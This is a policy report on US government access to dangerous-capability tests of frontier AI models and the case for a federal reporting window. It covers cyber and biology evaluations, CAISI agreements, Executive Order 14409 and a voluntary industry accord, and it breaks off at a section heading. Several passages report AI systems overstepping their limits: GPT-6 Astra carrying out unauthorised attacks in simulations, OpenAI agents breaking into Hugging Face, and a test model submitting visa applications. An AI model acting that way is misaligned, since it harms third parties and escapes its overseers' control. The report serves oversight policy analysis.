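# Government access to dangerous-capability tests of AI models, and the case for a federal reporting window

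## What dangerous-capability tests measure and who sees the results

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train such models on very large collections of text, code and images. Training produces the model weights, a long list of learned numbers, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. The same model can draft contracts, write software and answer questions about virology. A model's dangerous capabilities are those that could help cause severe harm, chiefly the ability to break into computer systems or to help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. A dangerous-capability test is a structured trial of whether, and how well, a model can do such things.

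Developers run most of these tests themselves, and in the United States they usually know the results before any government does. Proposals for a federal reporting window would set a deadline for developers to tell the government after they discover a dangerous capability, give officials a set period to test a model before its release, or do both. How useful a window would be depends on what the test results contain and who has them at each stage of a model's life.

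Much of the testing grew out of company policy. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the published safety policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine define capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would need stronger protection. Nine also specify when tests must take place, typically during training, before release and afterwards.

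### Why the same skill serves attackers and defenders

Some software mistakes, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider into a system. A security engineer who finds one can repair it, while an intruder can write an exploit, which is code that uses the vulnerability to take control of the machine. Both search for vulnerabilities in much the same way. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic never explicitly trained its Mythos Preview model for this work. They report that the skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both patching vulnerabilities and exploiting them.

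Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, benefited from AI models' ability to find security flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*, a scan with an older Anthropic model led to 22 security fixes in one version of Firefox, and Mythos then identified 271 vulnerabilities in a later version.

A developer therefore cannot predict a model's dangerous capabilities from its training plan and has to test for them. It also cannot easily remove the dangerous part of a skill while keeping the useful part, so companies add safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring) to keep users from accessing the dangerous capabilities.

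### A cyber test, step by step

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers work going back to November 2023. One UK AISI test, The Last Ones, is a cyber range, a simulated network in which experts have planted weaknesses. The model plays an intruder who already has a foothold in a company's network and must steal data from a protected internal database. The route has 32 steps, which the designers group under nine milestones. The model has to explore the network, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and take apart unfamiliar software to see how it works.

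*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a test setup in which the model runs inside a simple agent program. The program lets the model issue a command, read the result and choose the next command. The model has the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and some other cyber tools. It may use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, in one attempt.

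The score is the number of steps the model completes. It can be set beside other models' scores and UK AISI's estimate that a human would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. UK AISI later received a newer checkpoint (a saved state of the same model). *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished the attack in six of ten attempts, and also finished three of ten attempts on a second range that no earlier model had completed.

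The simulated network has no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. This finding is narrow but still concerning, because many real networks are small and weakly defended.

### A biology test, step by step

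Biological tests use stand-in tasks because no responsible tester would let a model help build a weapon. A system card reports a model's test results and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a trial with PhD-level biologists who had no background in bioweapons or biodefence. Each had 16 hours, within a three-day period, to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Anthropic chose the task because it requires the kind of specialised knowledge needed to work with catastrophic agents.

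Six participants had only the internet, ten had help from Opus 4.6, and twelve had help from a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards. In five further runs, Mythos Preview wrote the protocol alone, with extra tools. Graders scored every protocol on a 96-point rubric that includes 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

Anthropic's benchmark for a notable result was a group average below 1.8 critical failures. Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, well short of that benchmark, and those with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, while the model alone averaged 4.0. The Mythos group did significantly better than the internet-only group, but nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. The groups were small, and Anthropic stressed that carrying out even a perfect protocol in the laboratory is hard. Other tests measure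 laboratory work directly. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes UK AISI's conclusion that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model's help.

Other tests of Mythos Preview gave more worrying results than the protocol trial. On two automated exercises in planning how to acquire a pathogen, the model scored 0.81 and 0.94 against a benchmark of 0.80. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.574, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. Anthropic judged it hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a known weapon, and applied strong safeguards anyway. The "result" in biology is a judgement that a company makes from a dozen or so uneven pieces of evidence, so an agency that received only one score could easily be misled.

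### Uplift, elicitation and the version without safeguards

The internet-only group is used to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had. The result depends on which earlier tools are used for comparison. Anthropic measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, uses the tools available in 2021, so the two companies can mean somewhat different things when they report uplift.

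Controlled trials are slow, so developers also ask experts for ratings. Anthropic has specialists work through an attack scenario with the model and grade its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could offer). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, a model from September 2026, reports a median grade of 2 from the biologists, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists put the model on a par with a knowledgeable expert, but another gave it a 0.

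These scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make, through prompts, tools or further training, to bring out a model's full ability. ExploitBench, a test of exploit-writing, counts how many of 16 capabilities a model demonstrates on the way from a crash to full control of a program. Anthropic first let Mythos 5.1 stop at any point. In a second round, the software told it to keep trying if it stopped early, and the average rose from 11.80 to 12.61. Scores can also depend on the computing budget. On UK AISI's range, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. It seems best to read a score as the minimum a model can do, because a low score may reflect either a weak model or too little effort by the testers. Officials who receive the score face the same difficulty in interpreting it.

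Safeguards can also make a test understate a model's ability, because refusing a request lowers the model's score. Developers therefore keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Anthropic used one for its biological trials because refusals had been lowering scores.

Testing only the public version of a model can greatly understate what the underlying model can do. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, had the relevant safeguards lifted. Their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also have identical weights. Yet Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, on cyber tests, because its filters catch the requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. An official who tested only the public form would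 learn how well the filters work, which is useful, but not what someone could do with the model after stealing its weights or getting past the filters.

### From the first test to public release

Mythos Preview is a useful example of how a model moves through a company because Anthropic published the dates. The company tested snapshots, or saved copies of the model, at various points in training. Early signs of strong abilities worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use the model widely, which it had never done before. Internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own model before or without release to customers, began on February 24, 2026.

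The most important discoveries came during the weeks of internal use. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview, when a user told it to, could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and every major web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Mythos Preview turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a working exploit the next morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to build exploits concerned them most, more than its ability to find flaws, because it could combine the pieces into a complete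 attack. This ability has since grown. Anthropic reports that, on a formal version of the Firefox test, Mythos 5 produced working exploits in 88.4% of trials and Mythos 5.1 in 98.0%.

METR, UK AISI and the research group Epoch AI tested the model before its release. Anthropic says in its general account of outside testing that the recipients included government organisations, which it does not name there. All these outside testers had the model because Anthropic chose to provide it.

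On April 7, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic published the system card. It also announced that it would hold the model back from general release and offer it to partners for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. From that day the public could read part of the company's results. Anthropic withheld the details of the software flaws because more than 99% of them still had no patch. The owners of the faulty software learn of the flaws through private bug reports, on a separate timetable.

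General users had to wait until Fable 5 was released in June. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the current public model still sends many cyber and biology queries to less capable models. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and periodic risk reports covering all its models. The August 2026 report described the situation as of July 15. This schedule can miss changes between publications. After Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, for example, a later checkpoint doubled the model's success rate on The Last Ones. UK AISI said that large jumps in capability do not always need a new release.

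### Why officials took notice

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against "hand-wringing about safety". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* traces the administration's change of mood in spring 2026 to Anthropic's Mythos model. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects national security systems, was using the model to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft products. Officials also began to discuss a formal government review of new models, similar to the Biden-era testing order that President Trump had revoked on his first day back in office.

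The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, already tested AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic had been submitting models to it since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI then agreed to do the same, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, often of versions with reduced safeguards, but it could not block a release or compel a company to submit a model.

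OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested, completing The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. On April 30, the software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available. Anthropic had published its own results 23 days earlier.

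## Notice, reports, access and approval compared

A government that wants to learn about a model like Mythos Preview before the public does could ask for notice, a report, access or approval. Notice means officials know that a model exists or has crossed a capability threshold. A report gives them information about the model, its tests or an incident. Access lets an agency test the model itself. Approval means the developer may not release the model until the government agrees. Some of these demand much more from a developer than others, and a law that secures one may leave officials without the rest.

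### What each one adds

Notice mainly lets officials know whom to question and about what. It can come very early. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies tell the government about large training runs while they are still planning them. Regulators could later require a risk assessment before each run, and eventually require their own approval, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. But officials learn little from notice about how dangerous a model is. An official who hears that a model has crossed a cyber threshold doesn't know whether it could break into a small office or a large bank.

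A report helps officials judge how serious the danger is and who should prepare for it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers hand over safety test results with the underlying code and data, evidence of dangerous capabilities, records of incidents and near misses, and a description of safeguards. National security experts who read such a report could propose further tests. But the developer chose the tests, ran them and wrote them up. If its elicitation was poor, the report will understate the model's capabilities, and officials who have only the report may never notice.

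An agency with access to a model can check the developer's results and run tests that the developer cannot, including classified ones. How much it learns depends on the terms of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it and time to test it. Testers with "black-box" access can only send prompts and read the answers, while those with "white-box" access can also inspect the model's internal workings and train it further. Time is often short. UK AISI and Apollo Research, another outside tester, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers also do better work when they know how the developer ran its own tests, so access is more useful when the agency also has the developer's report.

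Any agency can test a model after its public release, but this is a poor substitute because the model's safeguards interfere with testing. Charnock and colleagues add that usage limits may prevent testers from running a test enough times to get a statistically sound result.

An approval requirement lets the government decide whether a model can be released. Without one, officials could know everything the developer knows and still be unable to stop the release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Anthropic for a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Current federal policy does not formally require approval. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence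 Innovation and Security* (2026), offers agencies voluntary access and does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Practice may differ from the text. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that President Trump has acquired "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" without any statute.

### A reporting window has two clocks

A reporting window, the set time for informing the government, can include a reporting deadline, a pre-release access period, or both. The time allowed before the reporting deadline starts when a capability or incident is discovered. The pre-release access period is the time an agency has to test the model, counted back from the planned release.

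Suppose, for illustration, that a law sets a ten-day reporting deadline and a 30-day pre-release access period. On March 1 a developer finds that its new model can take over well-defended networks. Its staff use the model until the company releases it on September 1. If the law contained only the access period, the agency would receive the model on August 2, 154 days after the discovery, and the developer would have complied with the law. The reporting deadline would have required the developer to tell the agency by March 11.

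Now suppose the developer makes the discovery on June 1 and releases the model on June 5. With only the reporting deadline, a report on June 11 would be on time, although the public would already have had the model for six days. An access period would have given the agency the model by May 6, and the agency's testers might have found the ability first. But the access period ends at release, so only the reporting deadline would cover a danger the developer discovers in October.

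The cryptography findings of 2026 resemble the March example. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A pre-release access period alone would not have guaranteed that the government learned of the weaknesses before the companies were ready to release those models. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but they are withholding the exact discovery timelines, so the public cannot check how promptly.

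Each deadline also depends on a date that the developer largely controls. The date of discovery is hard to determine when a capability emerges gradually over many tests. For instance, Anthropic's verdict on Mythos Preview's biological abilities was uncertain, so it isn't obvious when a ten-day deadline would have started. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* and found wide agreement that definitions of dangerous capabilities are too vague. They warn that companies afraid of liability might report too much and swamp the agency, while others might report too little because they doubt that the law protects them if they report.

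"Release" is ambiguous too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on the model before its release. An access period counted back from public release could therefore begin after many outsiders already have the model. The executive order instead counts back from release to other trusted partners, meaning organisations that receive a model before the public, such as operators of critical infrastructure. This choice matters for a model like Mythos Preview, which went to partners first.

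Planned release dates also change. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed a release by six weeks to work on new protections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow. Postponing a release gives testers more time, but moving it forward would leave them less, unless the law made the developer wait out the full period. Such a rule would impose a short delay but would not amount to approval, because the developer could release the model when the period ended, whatever the agency had found.

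### Four hard cases

If a developer tells an agency that its model has crossed a biological threshold but withholds the tests, officials have notice but very little of a report. Google DeepMind's safety framework, in the version that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses, allows this. The company "aims" to share relevant information with governments if a model reaches a critical capability level that poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and that information "may" include test results. The assessment scores this part of the framework at 50% and calls for more precise wording. When the evidence is as mixed as it was for Mythos Preview, officials who see only the conclusion cannot tell a clear result from a marginal one. Developers may have good reason to fear leaks, but Charnock and colleagues note that other industries deal with this by letting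 reviewers read sensitive documents on site.

Even an agency with real access may test an earlier version than the one that ships. Its findings may then not apply to the model people use, because a later checkpoint can be much stronger, as Mythos Preview's was. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, a developer has to specify which tested versions, if any, were identical to the released model. If none was, it has to estimate the difference in capability. *Silent Updates* (2026), which covers models already on the market, gives a company credit only if an outsider can connect the model customers reach to a specific published safety evaluation. A label such as "latest" is not enough, because it can point to different models over time.

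Agencies should not wait for the final version, because they might then have only a few days to test it. A better rule would let them start early and require the developer to identify each version and disclose material changes. Repeating every test after every small update would be expensive, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that basic access might be enough for minor updates.

An agency may also find a danger in the right version and be unable to delay the release. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests the institute ran before OpenAI released the model publicly. With its cyber filters off, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulated cyber exercises more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. UK AISI could inform OpenAI and the public but could not order OpenAI to delay the release.

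US officials have run into a similar limit. In May, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration lacked the authority to make developers submit their models for vetting. Later in the year, at least three companies told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration asked them to pause that work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, so officials can sometimes get their way without clear legal power, though developers and the public would find it hard to predict when.

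Findings can be useful even when nobody can delay the release. O'Brien and colleagues propose a government coordinator that would pass reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond. Governments could secure vulnerable systems, developers could reduce the immediate risk, and the companies that supply computing power could tighten security. In one of their scenarios, a developer finds an offensive cyber capability before release, and the government works with developers to use the same capability to protect critical infrastructure. How useful the warning is then depends on how much the defenders can repair before the release.

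That time matters most when a developer publishes the model weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters or withdraw the model after a bad finding, but it can do neither with copies on other people's machines. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. Barnett rates the release of a "catastrophically dangerous" model as almost impossible to reverse. The term covers models that could cause catastrophic harm, substantially help to build others that could, or do either after modification, so the rating does not apply to every open model. If an agency began testing such a model only after publication, it could do little more than warn defenders,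 and requiring approval at that point would not help either.

### What reliable visibility requires

Officials have reliable visibility if they can count on getting the information they need in time to use it. The cases above suggest five requirements: the information must be timely, be complete, be checkable, cover every relevant developer, and reach someone able to act on it.

Timely reporting calls for both clocks, since each covers models that the other misses. It also depends on the reporting threshold. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a hypothetical government-led project, recommends a significant buffer between the capabilities that staff must report and those that would trigger a pause. The same reasoning seems to apply to private developers, because if they had to report only once a model was too dangerous to release, officials would have no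 time to prepare.

For a complete account, officials need the results that support the developer's conclusion and those that count against it. They also need to know which version of the model the developer tested, how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities, and which safeguards were on. To check that account, officials would usually need access to the model. Raw test results would be a weaker substitute, because officials could use them to find a bad analysis but not a test the developer never ran. In either case, officials must be able to match what they examined to the model in use.

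Coverage matters because an attacker can choose the least protected model. Knowing everything about Mythos Preview would have helped officials little in April 2026 if they had known nothing about its publicly available rival, GPT-5.5. Voluntary access can also lapse. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. Foreign developers are even harder to cover because a US reporting duty may not apply to them. UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed-weight US models on cyber capability. If a foreign developer publishes a model's weights, agencies can make such comparisons without its help, though they may have to wait until everyone else has the model too. They might be unable to test models that a company keeps for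 internal use.

An agency can act without being a regulator with a veto, for example by getting software repaired, warning hospitals or persuading a developer to wait. Kolt and colleagues list four characteristics that matter in a government recipient: the security to protect sensitive information, the technical skill to understand it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially. An agency with the skill but not the authority would need a dependable way to pass its findings to one that has the authority.

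These requirements can conflict. A developer that has to report within days may not have time to finish careful tests, but waiting for complete results may delay the report too long. A law could ease this by requiring a short notice soon after discovery and a full report later. Completeness and security are harder to reconcile, because any detail that helps officials judge a dangerous capability could also help someone who stole the report.

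## What agencies get under voluntary agreements

US agencies learn about unreleased models mostly because developers choose to show them. CAISI has tested models under agreements with individual companies since 2024. In 2026 President Trump added a voluntary framework for reviewing models with strong cyber capabilities. He later added an accord in which six companies promised to hire outside auditors. The testing agreements and the framework give officials access to models, while the accord mainly sends information to the companies' own boards.

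### The testing agreements

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. On August 29, 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, both companies would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and would work with it on ways to measure and reduce risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so a company that stopped sharing its models would presumably face no legal penalty.

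NIST had presented the agreements as building on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but they continued after Trump revoked the order in January 2025. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the older ones to fit the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the announcement as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

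The emphasis had moved from safety research to national security. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* lists helping the government understand how American AI compares with that of other countries as one purpose. Companies get a primary point of contact in government for testing, and feedback that they may use or ignore. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where an intelligence agency could, for example, try a model on attack methods that it would never describe to a private company.

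By the time of the May announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were not yet public. That total is hard to interpret because the agreements cover testing both before and after release, and CAISI did not break it down by company, subject or date. It might reflect careful testing of every major model or many short tests of a few. The announcement also contains no findings. Some of CAISI's results are public, such as its joint assessment with UK AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the 2024 agreements made no provision for public transparency about testing.

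The announcements mention no minimum testing time and no duty for developers to hand over their own results, so it's unclear what CAISI can count on for the next model. Officials may know much more than the public does.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump's order of June 2, 2026, created another way for officials to see models early. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to build a test for cyber capabilities and a framework for reviewing models that pass a threshold on it. The order assigned this work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. They had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director, but CAISI has no named role.

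Under section 3(a), the agencies must develop a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model meets it after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The Commerce Department is not on this list. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

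The case for keeping the threshold secret is plausible. Adversaries could learn from a published threshold which abilities worry the NSA, and a developer could tune a model to score just below it. But a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether its model is covered.

Section 3(b)(i) of the order lets developers ask the government whether a model "under development" is covered. This is the closest section 3 comes to early notice, because a company could ask months before a release. But a company that would rather avoid a review can choose not to ask.

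*Access before release, 3(b)(ii).* A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that gave access only two days before that release would still comply with the order. Protections for the developer include confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property requirements, and safeguards against misuse by insiders.

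Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and the company announced its partner programme on April 7. If the order had been in force and partners had first received the model on April 7, a full 30-day period would have begun on March 8. Officials could then have started testing 12 days after internal use began, which would have been a large improvement on learning from the system card.

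Under section 3(b)(iii) of the order, developers and the government can also choose together which trusted partners get a covered model early. Other parts of the order support this defensive work. Section 2 provides for the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with other agencies to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. CISA must also help bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. However, the order came with no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal year 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

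Under section 3(c), section 3 may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models. But the government keeps its other legal powers and can still use them to stop a release. The administration used one that same month, when it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and effectively took both off the market for a time.

Section 3 covers cyber capabilities but not biological ones. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but was mediocre at hacking, would fall below the threshold. Such a model may be rare, since general improvements tend to raise both abilities. But even when a model is covered for its cyber capabilities, section 3 does not direct officials to test its biological ones. CAISI's agreements look more useful here because they concern national security capabilities in general, although the May announcement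 does not mention biology.

### How 90 days became 30

An earlier draft of the order had a much longer access period. In *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, LaCasse reports that developers would have submitted models for review up to 90 days ahead, and that this was the only significant difference from the text Trump signed. Trump had planned to sign the draft on May 21, but he abruptly rejected it after talking to David Sacks, according to Politico reporting that LaCasse cites. Sacks had left his post as White House AI adviser in March but still co-chaired the president's science and technology council.

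Trump gave competition as his reason, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). His officials disagreed about how much to restrict AI models. Sacks favoured a pro-innovation approach, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos because foreign adversaries might use them as weapons. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued for a voluntary first look at new models, and the final order is close to their position.

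The dispute seems to have been more about time than compulsion. Tech Policy Press found that both the May draft and the June order ruled out mandatory licensing, although some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the signed order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step.

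Cutting the period to 30 days took useful time from testers, but a 90-day period would have caused problems too. For Mythos Preview, a 90-day period ending on April 7 would have begun on January 7, seven weeks before Anthropic's staff started using the model, so officials would have had to test a less finished version. If officials had received the model on February 24 and insisted on 90 days, the partners would have waited until May 25 to start looking for flaws in their own systems. A long review can therefore delay the defenders it is supposed to help, unless they get the model during the review.

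### The framework the public cannot read

The agencies met their deadline. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* reports an official's statement that the framework was complete, but quotes none of its text because the White House did not release it. The official would not say how the government would disclose results, which metrics it would use or when the arrangement would take effect. Officials were still working out these details with the companies.

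On August 4, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies at the White House. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the companies reviewed a current draft of the framework, and that it was unclear whether the text was final. The White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

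What the public knows about the framework comes from anonymous sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that the government had not clearly defined the last two conditions. A mix of administration officials would run the reviews, with no single agency in charge. According to Nolan, the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. There is no public list of the models they have since submitted.

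Under the reported terms, companies should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible and avoid sending early checkpoints. Officials are then more likely to test the version people will use, but they see it late, when the company has a launch planned and changes are expensive.

The other term concerns internal use. During the review, submitted models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models", a phrase Nolan takes from Axios. Nolan thinks this probably means the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would cover internal use, which most proposals miss, but only for a month, and the staff could have been using the model for months before that. The restriction would also burden companies whose engineers rely on their newest model, and it might discourage some from submitting one.

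Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, appear to fall outside the framework. Smaller companies that build these models worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. The exclusion is a bigger problem for officials, because nobody can take back weights once they are published.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to get it. The government produced 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything of substance in them was blacked out. The pages did show that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part in the discussions. In mid-September the lawsuit was continuing, and the group's lead counsel expected to agree soon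 on a schedule for further releases.

Officials at agencies such as the NSA can see test results and learn a lot about a model even when the terms of their access are secret. But a developer that can't see those terms may not know what to submit or when, and outsiders cannot check whether the reviews take place, how long they last or whether officials treat competitors alike. The reasons for classifying a benchmark do not apply to basic terms such as who is covered and how many days the government gets.

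### The accord and the auditors

On September 29, Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Safety incidents had pushed the companies towards the accord, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

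*Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* (Singh, 2026) describes the accord's four parts. Companies are to set up internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They are to give the staff who oversee those controls enough power to stop models from hacking into systems. An external auditor is to assess independently whether the controls work. An independent board committee is to receive reports from the auditors and from the teams that run the controls.

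None of these published commitments gives a federal agency a report or access to a model. Auditors would examine whether a company's monitoring works, not how well a model can attack a network. They would report their conclusions to the board, and the company could refuse an agency's request to see them.

Trump defended self-policing partly by saying that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models. CAISI's 40 evaluations are good evidence against this, at least for measuring capabilities. The accord itself includes a line that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

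Trump also promised to name someone to oversee the agreement. On October 4 he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which would consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). A State Department spokesman said that a test model of Anthropic's had submitted visa applications, and Gold reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) that this incident prompted the task force's first action. By mid-October the task force had told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). This instruction brings officials closer to a reporting channel than the accord did. But it appears to concern models that have already misbehaved, so a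 company that found a dangerous capability in an uneventful test might have nothing to report.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the task force met the six companies. The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives each company until December 31, 2026, to engage an outside auditor and set up an internal team, both of which would monitor the safety of its models. The companies must also announce by then how they will introduce the internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls must be in place by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

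These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor. But the dates are voluntary and apply to the start of the work. Stan (2026) pointed out on December 6, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

### How far officials can count on these arrangements

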